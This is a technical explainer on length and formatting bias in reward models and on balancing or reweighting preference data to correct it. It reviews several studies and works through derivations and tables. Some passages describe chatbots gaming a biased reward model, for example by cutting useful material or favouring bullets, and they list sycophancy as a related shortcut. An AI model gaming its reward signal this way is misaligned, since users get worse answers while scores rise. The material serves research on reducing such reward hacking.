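Another ablation sets the penalty to zero but keeps the sampling. The chatbot's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses with GPT-4's, then falls from 13.8% to 11.7% on one dataset and from 7.6% to 6.9% on another. The penalty therefore seems to help beyond what balanced sampling provides. None of these ablations removes only the sampling or varies the temperature.

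### Singhal and colleagues' experiment

Singhal and colleagues published the fullest test of this balancing in 2023. They trained reward models from LLaMA-7B, which is small by current standards, on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD. They grouped pairs by the difference in length between the two responses, using bins ten tokens wide, and discarded pairs from each bin until the longer response was preferred as often as the shorter one.

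They measured accuracy and the correlation between reward and length as before, then used PPO to train chatbots against the reward models. A panel of 12 simulated annotators, all running on OpenAI's language models, compared how the chatbots answered 500 held-out prompts.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original data | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy, balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
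| Accuracy of always choosing the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward–length correlation, original data | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Reward–length correlation, balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Chatbot's average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| After PPO, original data | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| After PPO, balanced data | omitted | 148 | 82 |
| Balanced chatbot's win rate against the original-data chatbot | omitted | 57% | 44% |

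Balancing removed the positive correlation with length on WebGPT and Stack, but accuracy fell by seven to nine points on all three datasets. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model did worse than always choosing the longer response. Its accuracy was 52.6%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points on a test set of about 1,600 pairs, so it may have been little better than guessing. Singhal and colleagues left WebGPT out of the PPO comparison for this reason.

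Part of the drop comes from the test sets, which favour longer responses just as the training data did. Zhao and colleagues point out that length bias can inflate a model's accuracy when the chosen response is longer in most test pairs, so removing the bias should lower accuracy somewhat.

Balancing the test set probably accounts for only two or three points of the nine-point drop on WebGPT. Bu and colleagues' figures imply accuracies of about 81% when the longer response won and 36% when the shorter one did. A model with those accuracies would score 61% on a test set with WebGPT's imbalance and 58.5% on a balanced one.

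The smaller training set probably doesn't explain the low accuracy either. Confidence-based truncation, which drops pairs according to how confidently a first reward model scores them, kept only half of the WebGPT data and still reached 58.8% accuracy. A random subset the same size as the balanced one would be a better control. Singhal and colleagues attribute the result to reward models being brittle because they fail to learn much from most pairs. On WebGPT, the reward model seems to have learned little once it could no longer use length.

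Balancing worked best on Stack. The reward model stayed above chance, and the chatbot trained with it wrote answers averaging 148 tokens. These were shorter than its answers before PPO and much shorter than those of the chatbot trained with the original reward model, which averaged 257 tokens. The simulated annotators preferred the shorter answers 57% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that technical questions offer features other than length that a reward model can learn easily.

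The 57% is hard to interpret, however, because the generation limit was 256 tokens. The original chatbot's answers averaged 257 tokens, so nearly all of them hit the limit, and many probably stopped mid-sentence. The balanced chatbot may have won partly because it finished its answers.

Results from another of their methods suggest that the improvement did not require shorter answers. This method adds pairs in which a response to the prompt is preferred to a response to a different prompt, which teaches the reward model to score relevant responses higher. On Stack, the resulting chatbot averaged 256 tokens and won 58% of comparisons with the original one. The method lowered the correlation with length to between 0.35 and 0.43 across the three datasets. It reduced the length bias less than balancing did on WebGPT and Stack, but it kept accuracy at or above its original level on all three datasets.

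On RLCD, the correlation with length barely changed, even though longer and shorter responses now won equally often. The chatbot's answers still grew from 59 to 82 tokens during PPO, about two-thirds of the growth with the original reward model. They won 44% of comparisons with answers from the chatbot trained with the original reward model. The model before PPO won only 37%, so training with the balanced reward model probably still helped, but less than training with the original one.

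### Later evidence

Bu and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to a replication. According to Lamparth and colleagues, it showed that length balancing weakened the correlation between reward and length, but also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on pairs where annotators favoured the longer response. The weaker correlation and lower accuracy match the results on WebGPT and Stack.

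The fall in overall accuracy is stronger evidence that balancing did harm than the increase in failures is, because removing a preference for length would increase these failures even if overall accuracy stayed the same. The uncorrected model failed on only about 19% of the WebGPT pairs that the longer response won. A model with the same overall accuracy and no preference for length would fail on about 39% of them.

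*One Bias After Another* found that an older reward model rewarded verbosity, while state-of-the-art models can penalise it. Discarding pairs that the longer response won could strengthen such a penalty, so it is worth testing the uncorrected model first. Wang and colleagues severely overcorrected when they weighted pairs by length alone instead of discarding them. Accuracy fell by 41 points on RM-Bench's Easy split and rose by 30 on its Hard split, although they had not tuned the weights for this purpose.

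### Repeating pairs instead of discarding them

A developer can also balance the data without discarding any pairs by repeating pairs from the smaller group in each bin. In the earlier example, this raises the number of pairs won by the longer response from 180 to 220 in the first bin, and the number won by the shorter response from 130 to 240 in the second and from 70 to 210 in the third. The training set grows from 1,050 to 1,340 examples, so training takes about 28% longer, but the set still contains only 1,050 different pairs.

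The 70 shorter wins in the third bin now appear three times each, so a large reward model may memorise details of the individual responses. Once it scores these pairs correctly this way, their loss is close to zero and they no longer reduce its reliance on length. Repetition also multiplies labelling errors. If 23 of the 70 labels are wrong, the model is trained on 69 mislabelled examples.

There is little evidence on how serious this memorisation is for reward models. Singhal and colleagues cite earlier work that found one pass through the data best for avoiding overfitting, and they usually trained for one or two passes. In a separate analysis, they trained for five passes and saw no significant fall in held-out accuracy. Two or three copies may therefore be tolerable, though repeating a small, unusual group differs from repeating the whole dataset.

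A compromise is to limit each pair to two copies and discard the surplus from the larger group. The third bin then has 140 examples on each side, and the training set has 1,200 in total. Setting aside the held-out pairs before copying anything prevents copies of the same pair from ending up in both the training and test sets.

### Balancing several features

Balancing length can leave formatting unbalanced. Lamparth and colleagues warn that correcting a single bias can redirect training towards other features that go with it. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs in which one response is longer and one has more bullet points:

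| The longer response has… | Pairs | Longer wins | Shorter wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| more bullets | 600 | 420 | 180 |
| fewer bullets | 400 | 180 | 220 |

The longer response wins 60% of these pairs, and the one with more bullets wins 64%. Balancing on length alone keeps 800 pairs, and the response with more bullets still wins 62.5% of them. Balancing each row separately keeps 720 pairs, 80 fewer, and the longer response and the one with more bullets then each win exactly half the time.

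The number of groups grows quickly with more features. Three length bins give three groups to balance. Recording whether the longer response has more, the same or fewer bullets makes nine groups, and doing the same for bold text and headers makes 81. With 1,050 pairs spread evenly across 81 groups, each group has about 13 pairs. Even if no feature affects which response wins, balancing then discards over a fifth of the data because of chance imbalances, compared with about 4% for three groups. Beyond two or three features, it is more practical to combine them into a single number, such as the regression's predicted probability that a response wins, and correct for that.

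## Weighting pairs by how predictable the winner is from surface features

The predicted probability that a response wins, given its surface features, can also determine each pair's weight in the loss. Pairs whose winner was easy to guess get less weight, and pairs in which the predicted loser won get more.

### Deriving the weight

Suppose a developer has shuffled the order of the responses in each pair, so that A and B each win half the time. Let g stand for the feature gaps, y for the winner (A or B) and P(y | g) for the probability of that winner given the gaps. The importance weight is

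w = 0.5 / P(y | g)

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, derive a general version of this weighting for any label and any nuisance variable. Each example's weight is the label's overall probability divided by its probability given the nuisance. For preference pairs, shuffling the order of the two responses makes the overall probability 0.5.

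To see why this works, take all the pairs with the same gaps g. A wins a share P(A | g) of them, and each of those wins has a weight of 0.5 / P(A | g). The two sides therefore have equal weight:

P(A | g) × 0.5 / P(A | g) = 0.5 = P(B | g) × 0.5 / P(B | g)

This holds for every value of g, so in the weighted data the gaps no longer help predict the winner. The weights also average 1 at every value of g, so each size of gap keeps its original share of the data.

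If length agreement is 63% and the only feature is which response is longer, pairs won by the longer response get a weight of 0.5/0.63 = 0.79. Pairs won by the shorter one get 0.5/0.37 = 1.35. For the earlier example with 1,050 pairs in three length bins, the weights are as follows, with longer wins before the slash and shorter wins after it:

| Length gap | Pairs | Weight per pair | Total weight |
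|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 words | 180 / 220 | 1.11 / 0.91 | 200 / 200 |
| 51–150 words | 240 / 130 | 0.77 / 1.42 | 185 / 185 |
| Over 150 words | 210 / 70 | 0.67 / 2.00 | 140 / 140 |

Pairs with gaps over 150 words still make up 27% of the data, compared with 18% after discarding. The weighted set carries about as much information as 930 equally weighted pairs (its effective sample size), while discarding leaves 760. But random labelling errors gain influence, as they do with discarding. A 10% error rate puts about 18% of the top bin's weight on wrong labels.

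Puli and colleagues tested their method on images in which a nuisance predicted the label in the training set and the relationship reversed in the test set. On coloured digits, ordinary training reached 10% accuracy and their method reached 75%, the most that a model ignoring colour can achieve. On chest X-rays from two sources, accuracy rose from 37% to 61%. Weighting the data to make the label independent of the nuisance does not guarantee that a model will ignore the nuisance, so the method also penalised the model for encoding it.

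### Estimating the probability

The regression used to audit the dataset already predicts the winner from the feature gaps. If s is the predicted log-odds in favour of the response that won, the weight is

w = (1 + e^(−s)) / 2

A pair with no feature gaps has s = 0 and a weight of 1. The weight never falls below 0.5, however predictable the winner was, but it has no upper limit. At s = −3, where the regression gave the winner a 5% chance, the weight is 10.5. It helps to leave out the constant b₀ and use only gaps that change sign when A and B swap places, such as the difference in log length, because the weight is then the same however the shuffle ordered the two responses.

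A regression that fits the win rates poorly can leave some pairs less balanced than before weighting. In the three-bin example, the longer response wins 45%, 65% and 75% of the pairs. Suppose the gaps in the bins are exactly 25, 100 and 300 words. A regression on the word gap alone makes the log-odds rise in a straight line, and it predicts 52%, 60% and 76%. With weights from these predictions, the longer response has 43%, 56% and 48% of the weight, so the pairs with the smallest gaps are further from balance than they were. Estimating a separate probability for each bin avoids this, as does a regression that allows a curve.

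*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) shows how much the choice of weighting model can matter. It measures a rate on problems that a language model answered correctly, then weights those problems to estimate the rate for all problems. Weights from a logistic regression on the number of steps closed 23% of the difference between the two rates, while weights from probabilities estimated separately for each group of problems closed 34%.

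The regression has to include prompt type as an interaction with the gaps, because A and B share the same prompt. In the earlier dataset of harmful and ordinary prompts, the longer response won exactly half of all pairs, so a regression given only which response is longer would weight every pair at 1 and correct nothing. With the interaction, the few harmful-prompt pairs won by the longer response get a weight of 2.5, and those won by the shorter response, usually a refusal, get 0.63. A developer who wants to preserve the preference for refusals can set the weights on harmful prompts to 1.

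A flexible model such as a neural network can memorise which response won each pair. It then gives every winner a probability close to 1, so every pair gets a weight close to 0.5 and the weighting has no effect. To prevent this, Puli and colleagues split the data into several folds and compute the weights for each fold with a model trained on the others. Pairs that share a prompt should go in the same fold, since the model might otherwise recognise them.

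Held-out predictions can still be badly calibrated. Puli and colleagues warn that deep networks tend to produce inflated probabilities, and suggest either averaging several models or training with losses that target calibration. Suppose the longer response wins 75% of the pairs with large gaps, but the model predicts 90%. The weights are then 0.56 for pairs the longer response wins and 5 for pairs the shorter one wins, instead of 0.67 and 2. Pairs won by the shorter response end up with 75% of the total weight, so the bias is as large as before but in the opposite direction.

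To check calibration, a developer can group the held-out pairs by predicted probability and compare each group's average prediction with its actual win rate. A quicker check is to see whether the average weight is close to 1, as it should be. In the overconfident example, it is 1.67. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026), which weights sequences of decisions, suggests using weights of this kind to detect a wrong probability model but does not test the idea.

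### Clipping, normalising and rechecking

A few pairs with very large weights can dominate training, so researchers often cap the weights. A cap leaves some of the imbalance in place. If the longer response wins 90% of the pairs with a given length gap, the pairs it wins get a weight of 0.56 and the pairs it loses get a weight of 5. With a cap of 3, the pairs it wins still hold 62.5% of the total weight. A cap is not always needed. *Correctness Conditioning* used none, and its largest weight was 3.83, about twice the average.

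Capping lowers the average weight. Dividing all the weights by their average over the whole dataset brings the average back to 1, so the learning rate can stay the same. Dividing by the average of each training batch instead would weaken the correction, and with one pair per batch, every weight would become 1.

A developer can multiply each pair's loss by its weight or, as Puli and colleagues also suggest, sample pairs for each batch in proportion to their weights. Sampling prevents a pair with a weight of 10 from causing a single very large update, but the model then trains on that pair about ten times as often as on a pair with a weight of 1.

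After this, it is worth repeating the audit on the weighted data. Pairs won by the longer response should carry about half the weight in every length bin and for every prompt type the developer meant to balance. A new model trained to predict the winner from the feature gaps should do no better than chance on held-out pairs. This model should be of a different type from the one that produced the weights. If a linear model produced them, for example, decision trees are more likely than another linear model to find what it missed.

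### When one outcome almost never occurs

Weighting can balance the data only where both outcomes occur. *Counterfactual Reciprocal Recommender Systems for User-to-User Matching* (2025) states that a similar weighting of users' interactions gives an unbiased estimate if the probabilities are correct and none of the relevant ones is zero.

Suppose 1,000 pairs have responses that differ in length by more than 500 words, and the longer response wins in 998 of them. Those 998 pairs get a weight of 0.5 each, and the other two get 250 each. The two pairs carry half the group's weight, so the whole group is about as informative as eight equally weighted pairs. If one of the two labels is a mistake, a quarter of the group's weight trains the reward model on the wrong preference.

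If the shorter response never wins when the length gap is large, a regression might still predict, by extrapolating from smaller gaps, that the longer response wins 90% of the time. These pairs would then get a reasonable-looking weight of 0.56, even though there are no shorter wins to offset the longer ones. The developer can detect this by counting wins by size of gap, then drop these pairs or collect new ones in which a short response beats a much longer one.

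When the rare outcome does occur but would get an extreme importance weight, another formula keeps the weights small. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) describes an algorithm that trains a biased model and weights each example by the probability this model gave to the wrong labels, raised to a power γ. For a preference pair, this is the predicted probability that the losing response would win. With γ = 1, if the longer response wins 95% of the time, its wins get a weight of 0.05 and its losses get 0.95. Its wins and losses then have equal total weight, since 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.05 × 0.95, and no weight exceeds 1, whereas the importance weights would be 0.53 and 10.

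The drawback is that pairs with predictable winners count for less overall. In the three-bin example, pairs with gaps over 150 words would have 22% of the total weight instead of 27%. A higher power overcorrects, so with γ = 2, a length agreement of 63% becomes 37%.

### Why weights can fade in large networks

A large network can fit every training example, and the weights may then stop mattering. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weight ratios between the two classes ranging from 1:256 to 256:1. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relationship to how often a network answered "dog". Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random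 seed.

The Bradley–Terry loss shows why this can happen. Once a reward model ranks every training pair correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by making all the score differences larger. For a large difference d, the loss is approximately e^(−d), so the weighted loss is

w × e^(−d) = e^(−(d − ln w))

Doubling a pair's weight therefore has the same effect as making its score difference 0.69 smaller. This matters when the differences are around 1 but hardly matters when they are around 20. Byrd and Lipton build on a proof that a linear model trained long enough on separable data approaches a boundary that depends only on where the examples lie, not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain theoretically why the effect of weights fades in deep networks. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine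 Learning* (2024), later theory suggests that weights can still affect how well a network generalises when training stops after a limited number of steps.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied this problem using features that are spuriously correlated with the label. In one dataset of celebrity photos, gender predicted whether a person was blond. They weighted the photos so that every combination of gender and hair colour counted equally. The smallest network had an error rate of 25.6% on its worst combination, while large networks that fit all the training data had error rates above 60% on theirs.

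Their explanation is that large networks tend to learn the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples. A network can use gender for most photos and memorise the exceptions. Weighting makes the exceptions count for more but does not add any, so the network still has few examples to memorise. Discarding photos from the larger groups makes the exceptions a bigger share of the data. When Sagawa and colleagues did this, a large network had a worst-group error of only 15.1%, despite training on 3.4% of the photos. Its average error of 11.1% was about the same as the small network's 11.3%. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves a related result for a simpler classifier when the data contain many extreme values.

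The same reasoning gives a rough idea of when fading would matter for preference data. If length agrees with 63% of the labels, a reward model that follows length has to memorise the other 37%. A model that judges quality would have to memorise only 30% if it agreed with 70% of the labels. In the most imbalanced of Curci and colleagues' datasets, the longer response wins 87% of the time, so a model that follows length has to memorise only 13% of the pairs. Large networks are then more likely to keep relying on length despite the weights. In Sagawa and colleagues' simulations, larger models did worse on the worst group only when the imbalance was large and the misleading feature was informative enough.

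Reward models usually train for one or two passes, which leaves little time for the effect of the weights to fade. In the first pass, the model computes its loss on each pair before it could have memorised that pair. When Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases, the effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle, whereas developers normally fine-tune BERT for three or four.

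A developer who needs more passes can check whether the weights' effect is fading by comparing accuracy on the heavily weighted pairs with accuracy on similar held-out pairs. If the model gets nearly all of the training pairs right but does much worse on the held-out ones, it has probably memorised them. Stopping earlier helps, as does L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters and so keeps the score differences from growing indefinitely. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, L2 regularisation restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. They point out that the weights' effect then depends on the strength of the penalty, and that there is no obvious way to choose it.

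Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that discarding or reweighting data matched the best specialised methods on standard tests of worst-group accuracy. Knowing which group each example belonged to mattered more for choosing between trained models than for training them. This suggests choosing a reward model's stopping point and regularisation strength by its accuracy both on held-out pairs where the shorter response won and on the other held-out pairs.

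If the weights still lose their effect, the developer can use the same probabilities to discard pairs. Let p be the predicted chance that the response favoured by the surface features wins. The developer keeps every pair in which that response lost, and keeps the others with probability (1 − p)/p. With p = 0.63, this keeps 59% of the pairs that the favoured response won, so that it wins half of the remaining pairs. Puli and colleagues suggest a similar method that groups examples by a summary of the information the nuisance provides about the label.

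### A test with weights based only on length

Wang and colleagues' severe overcorrection came from an extreme form of length weighting, which they tested on a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B. They trained it for one pass on about 74,500 preference pairs. Their main method, patterning, weights each pair by its measured effect on the reward model, and they wanted to know whether length alone could do as well. They therefore gave the length-based weights a scale taken from patterning:

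w = 0.966 − (0.563 / 0.228) × z = 0.966 − 2.47z

Here z is the chosen response's length advantage in words, measured in standard deviations from the average advantage. The patterning weights have a mean of 0.966 and a standard deviation of 0.563, and their correlation with the length advantage is −0.228. Wang and colleagues applied the formula only when z was between −1 and 1, and gave all other pairs a weight of 1.

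The weight reaches zero at z = 0.966/2.47, or about 0.39, and is negative beyond that point. For pairs with negative weights, Wang and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses and used the weight's absolute value. The model therefore learned to prefer the rejected response when the chosen one was moderately longer than usual. If z followed a normal distribution, this would reverse about 19% of the labels.

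Balancing weights are never negative. The table compares the two, assuming for the balancing weights that the average length advantage is zero and that a response one standard deviation longer wins 63% of the time.

| Length advantage of chosen response (z) | Weight in the test | Balancing weight |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.00 | 1.95 |
| −1 | 3.44 | 1.35 |
| −0.5 | 2.20 | 1.15 |
| 0 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.27 | 0.88 |
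| 1 | −1.50 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The test was much more aggressive than balancing for moderate gaps, and made no correction for the largest ones. Its results, from a single training run, were:

| | RM-Bench Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 87.6 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 74.0 |
| Patterning | 74.0 | 68.7 | 54.3 | 72.5 |
| Length-only weights | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 64.6 |

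With length-only weights, the model did better on Hard than on Easy, so it had come to favour the shorter or plainer response. Its accuracy on Normal, where the styles match, fell by only 3.3 points, so it still distinguished good content from bad about as well as before. Most of the loss in accuracy on RM-Bench therefore came from the new bias against length. The 9.4-point drop on RewardBench 2, which has its own prompts and responses, suggests that this bias also lowers accuracy on other data.

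The 30-point change in Hard accuracy is probably not due to variation between runs, since the standard deviation across five runs on the original data was 1.2 points. The RewardBench 2 figures are less certain, because the original-data model scored 74.0 in this comparison but averaged 77.4 over those five runs.

The results also show that weights can strongly affect a 9-billion-parameter reward model in one pass, although the reversed labels probably account for part of the effect. They provide little evidence about how well balancing weights would work. Wang and colleagues did not tune the weights as a length correction. They tested weights of the form 1 − cz with c at about 2.5, and suggest that another value might give a stable trade-off. Any c up to 1 would avoid negative weights within one standard deviation, and the balancing weights in the table correspond to a c of about 0.27 for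 small gaps.

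## Why balanced labels can leave bias in place or reverse it

After balancing, surface features alone no longer predict which response wins. But a reward model also uses the content, and length can still help predict the winner when combined with content. A reward model trained on balanced pairs can therefore keep part of its preference for longer responses, or learn to penalise length instead.

### What a reward model learns from balanced pairs

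The result in this part is a calculation from the definition of the balancing weights, not a published finding. As before, g stands for the feature gaps that the developer balances. Let c stand for everything else about the pair, called "content" here for short. Since each pair's weight is 0.5 divided by the winner's probability given g, the odds that A wins in the weighted data are

[P(A | c, g) / P(A | g)] ÷ [P(B | c, g) / P(B | g)]

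Taking logarithms gives

learned log-odds = log-odds given c and g − log-odds given g alone

A reward model flexible enough to fit any pattern will learn these log-odds given enough pairs, because the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when predicted probabilities match the weighted win rates. Discarding or repeating pairs has the same effect as weighting them, because it changes the ratio of A's wins to B's wins by the same factor.

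The correction should subtract the annotators' bias, meaning their preference for the longer of two equally good responses. Balancing instead subtracts the log-odds that the longer response wins overall, which can be a very different number.

### When some of the bias remains

In a hypothetical dataset, every pair has the same length gap, and annotators favour the longer response by 1 logit (one unit of log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7). They also favour the response with better content by 2 logits, and this is the longer response in half of the pairs.

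When the longer response is better, its log-odds are 2 + 1 = 3 and it wins 95.3% of the time. When it is worse, its log-odds are −2 + 1 = −1 and it wins 26.9% of the time. Overall, it wins 61.1% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.45. Balancing subtracts 0.45 from the length bias of 1, leaving 0.55. The reward model would then give the longer of two equally good responses a 63% chance of winning, down from 73% before balancing.

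The longer response wins half of the weighted pairs despite this remaining bias because the weights also change how often the longer response is better. Pairs that the shorter response won get more weight, and the shorter response was usually better in those. The longer response is therefore better in only 42% of the weighted data, and the remaining bias raises its win rate to 50%.

Balancing removes less of the bias when content has more influence on the winner. The table keeps the bias at 1 logit and varies the content gap:

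| Content gap (logits) | Longer response wins | Balancing subtracts | Bias left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| ±1 | 69.0% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| ±2 | 61.1% | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| ±4 | 52.0% | 0.08 | 0.92 |

Statisticians call this effect the non-collapsibility of the odds ratio. The annotators are as biased in the row with content gaps of 4 logits as in the other rows, even though length agreement there is only 52%.

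### When balancing creates a penalty

Now suppose that annotators judge only content, and that the longer response is better by 2 logits in 75% of pairs and worse by 2 logits in the rest. Annotators then prefer the longer response 69.0% of the time, for log-odds of 0.80. Because there is no bias to remove, balancing teaches the reward model a length penalty of 0.80. The model would give the longer of two equally good responses only a 31% chance of winning. A chatbot trained against this reward model could raise its score by cutting useful material, as long as the cut lowered quality by less than 0.80 logits.

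In the table above, the row for biased annotators and content gaps of 1 logit has the same length agreement, 69.0%, so both datasets would get identical weights. Balancing would leave a bias of 0.20 towards length in one and a length penalty of 0.80 in the other. A developer cannot tell which of these datasets they have by counting how often the longer response wins.

A matched-content comparison can. Let m be the share of equally good pairs in which annotators choose the longer response. The bias is then the log-odds of m, and the effect of length after balancing is

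log-odds of m − log-odds of length agreement

If m is higher than length agreement, some length bias remains, and if it is lower, the reward model learns to penalize length. Some bias remains in the dataset with biased annotators and 2-logit content gaps, where m is 73.1% and length agreement is 61.1%. The model learns a penalty in the dataset where annotators judge only content, because m is 50% and length agreement is 69.0%.

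In the matched comparisons by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people did not prefer padding overall. If a dataset's annotators behaved the same way, m would be 50% or less, and full balancing would overcorrect whenever length agreement was above 50%.

The formula also suggests a different weight, with m in place of the overall win rate. For the biased annotators with 2-logit content gaps, wins by the longer response would get a weight of 0.5/0.731 = 0.68 and wins by the shorter one 0.5/0.269 = 1.86. These weights remove the whole bias, but wins by the longer response then make up only 37% of the total weight, so the weighted data must favour short responses for the reward model to be neutral. The rule assumes that the bias adds the same number of logits whatever the content, and that the people in the matched test resemble the original annotators. It is derived from algebra and needs to be tested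 in an experiment before anyone relies on it.

Partial balancing with a target set by expert relabelling addresses only one of the two problems. Where longer responses really are better, unbiased experts would also choose them more often, so the target would rise above 50% and the penalty would shrink. In the case with biased annotators, unbiased experts would choose the longer response half the time, so the target would stay at 50% and the bias of 0.55 would remain.

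### Average gaps and correlation with quality

Moya and colleagues approach the problem through averages and correlations of the feature gaps in a log-linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features. For one quality feature and one length feature, and in the notation of an ordinary reward model, their solution for the weight on length is

weight on length = 2 × (Q × m_L − C × m_Q) / (Q × L − C²)

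m_L and m_Q are the average length gap and the average quality gap, where each gap is the chosen response's value minus the rejected response's. L and Q are the averages of the squared length gap and the squared quality gap, and C is the average product of the two gaps. C is positive when longer responses tend to be better. The denominator is positive unless the two gaps are exactly proportional.

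The weight on length depends on the average length gap, m_L, and the correlation between length and quality, C, which Moya and colleagues call leakage. Balancing in narrow bins brings m_L to zero but does not, in general, bring C to zero. The remaining term is −C × m_Q, where m_Q is the average quality gap. Because chosen responses are better on average, m_Q is positive, so this term has the opposite sign to C. If longer responses tend to be better, a model trained on balanced data therefore gives length a negative weight and penalises it. *Selective Tie Learning* instead describes leakage as spurious features inheriting the predictive signal of quality, which suggests a positive weight.

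This agrees with both worked examples. After balancing, the longer response is better in 42% of the weighted pairs from the biased annotators, so C is negative and length keeps a positive weight. For the annotators who judge only content, the longer response is better in 62% of the weighted pairs, so C is positive and length gets a penalty.

In the original, unbalanced version of that second dataset, the two channels cancel. With the length gap set to 1, m_L is 0.38, m_Q is 1.52, Q is 4 and C is 1, so Q × m_L − C × m_Q = 4 × 0.38 − 1 × 1.52 = 0. Exact cancellation always occurs when annotators judge only content and choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, because the best-fitting model then ignores length. Moya and colleagues treat it as an exception that almost never occurs, which is true if the averages and correlations can take any values. When annotators choose by content alone,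 chosen responses are longer on average only because longer responses are better, so removing that average gap introduces a bias.

The formula also replaces the logistic curve with a straight line. According to Moya and colleagues, the resulting error in the probability is below 0.02 when scores differ by up to 1, and below 0.12 when they differ by up to 2. In the worked examples, where the differences reach 3, the formula gets the direction of the length weights right but understates their size, giving 0.23 and −0.35 instead of 0.55 and −0.80.

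The assumption of fixed features is harder to check. A real reward model learns its own features and might reward length on essay questions but ignore it on arithmetic. To see whether spurious features gain influence in such models too, Moya and colleagues used DPO to train a language model to recommend one of two hotels. Attributes such as price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. During training, the better hotel also tended to have a newer building, a larger lobby and more employees. The model was right on 92% of new pairs when this pattern held, 74% when the irrelevant attributes no longer tracked quality, and 64% when the pattern reversed. In a smaller neural network, accuracy on reversed pairs stayed near 25% even as the training set grew to 128,000 pairs.

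Nonlinear models can therefore also rely on spurious features. These experiments are weaker evidence about balancing, because the irrelevant attributes both differed on average between winner and loser and correlated with quality. A direct test would remove the average gap, keep the correlation, and check whether a large model learns the predicted penalty.

### Easy pairs and what the model learns first

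The calculations so far describe a model that has learned everything it can from the data. Singhal and colleagues studied what reward models learn during training. They trained for several passes and, after every pass except the noisy first one, recorded the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score for each pair. They then grouped the pairs by their average difference and computed length agreement within each group.

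The reward models' scores for the two responses stayed close on most pairs. On the rest, the longer response got the higher score steadily more often as the score difference grew, both when the models' predictions were right and when they were wrong. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT.

One plausible reason is that length can be compared in the same way in every pair. At the start of training, each pair changes the model by a similar amount. Every pair in which the longer response is preferred moves the model towards rewarding length, while a pair decided by a correct date teaches it little about judging other pairs. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) notes that researchers often explain shortcuts this way, citing the simplicity of the spurious feature and the tendency of large models to learn simple patterns first. It also proves a trade-off between reliance on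 a spurious feature and test loss, so some reliance can improve performance on data like the training set.

Singhal and colleagues suggest that reward models rely too much on a small set of easy, length-biased pairs and remain vulnerable to easy features even after balancing. They tried confidence-based truncation, which keeps only pairs with low-confidence predictions and should weaken the length bias if easy pairs cause it. The results partly support their explanation. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD and from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT, so most of the length bias on those two datasets did not depend on keeping the easy pairs.

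Balancing should also keep the model from learning length from easy pairs at the start of training, because pairs won by the longer response and pairs won by the shorter one then move it in opposite directions. This makes the correlation of 0.62 that remained on RLCD after balancing harder to explain. One possible explanation is that balancing removes the least bias when something other than length strongly influences which response wins. The original reward model's accuracy was highest on RLCD, which suggests that this was the case there. On WebGPT, where accuracy was lowest, the positive correlation disappeared. This ordering fits the explanation, but it comes from only three datasets.

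Another possible explanation is a feature that correlates with length. RLCD's rejected responses came from prompts that asked for unhelpful output, so a reward model could learn to reward an eager, helpful tone. If longer answers sound more eager and helpful, scores would rise with length even if the model did not use length itself.

### Features that nobody balanced

Everything outside g counts as content in the derivation, including bullet points and flattery if the developer balanced only length. Suppose the responses in each pair are equal in substance, and annotators favour bullets by 1 logit and don't care about length. If the response with bullets is the longer one in 80% of pairs, the longer response wins 63.9% of the time.

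Balancing on length gives the longer response a penalty of 0.57 logits but leaves the reward model's full preference for bullets in place. A short response with bullets now scores 1.57 logits higher than a long plain one, up from 1 in the original data. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to write short answers full of bullets. Balancing on both features at once would remove the preference for bullets without adding a length penalty.

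*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* argues more generally against handling such features one at a time. It treats verbosity, an agreeable tone and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as forms of the same problem, and changes the training objective to make rewards invariant to these shortcuts. This avoids a separate correction for each feature, but it means giving up the standard loss.

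Some biases will go unmeasured. If annotators reward confident wording, for example, and confidence is unrelated to length, balancing length leaves that preference in place. If the two are related, balancing length distorts the reward model's length weight, as in the bullet example.

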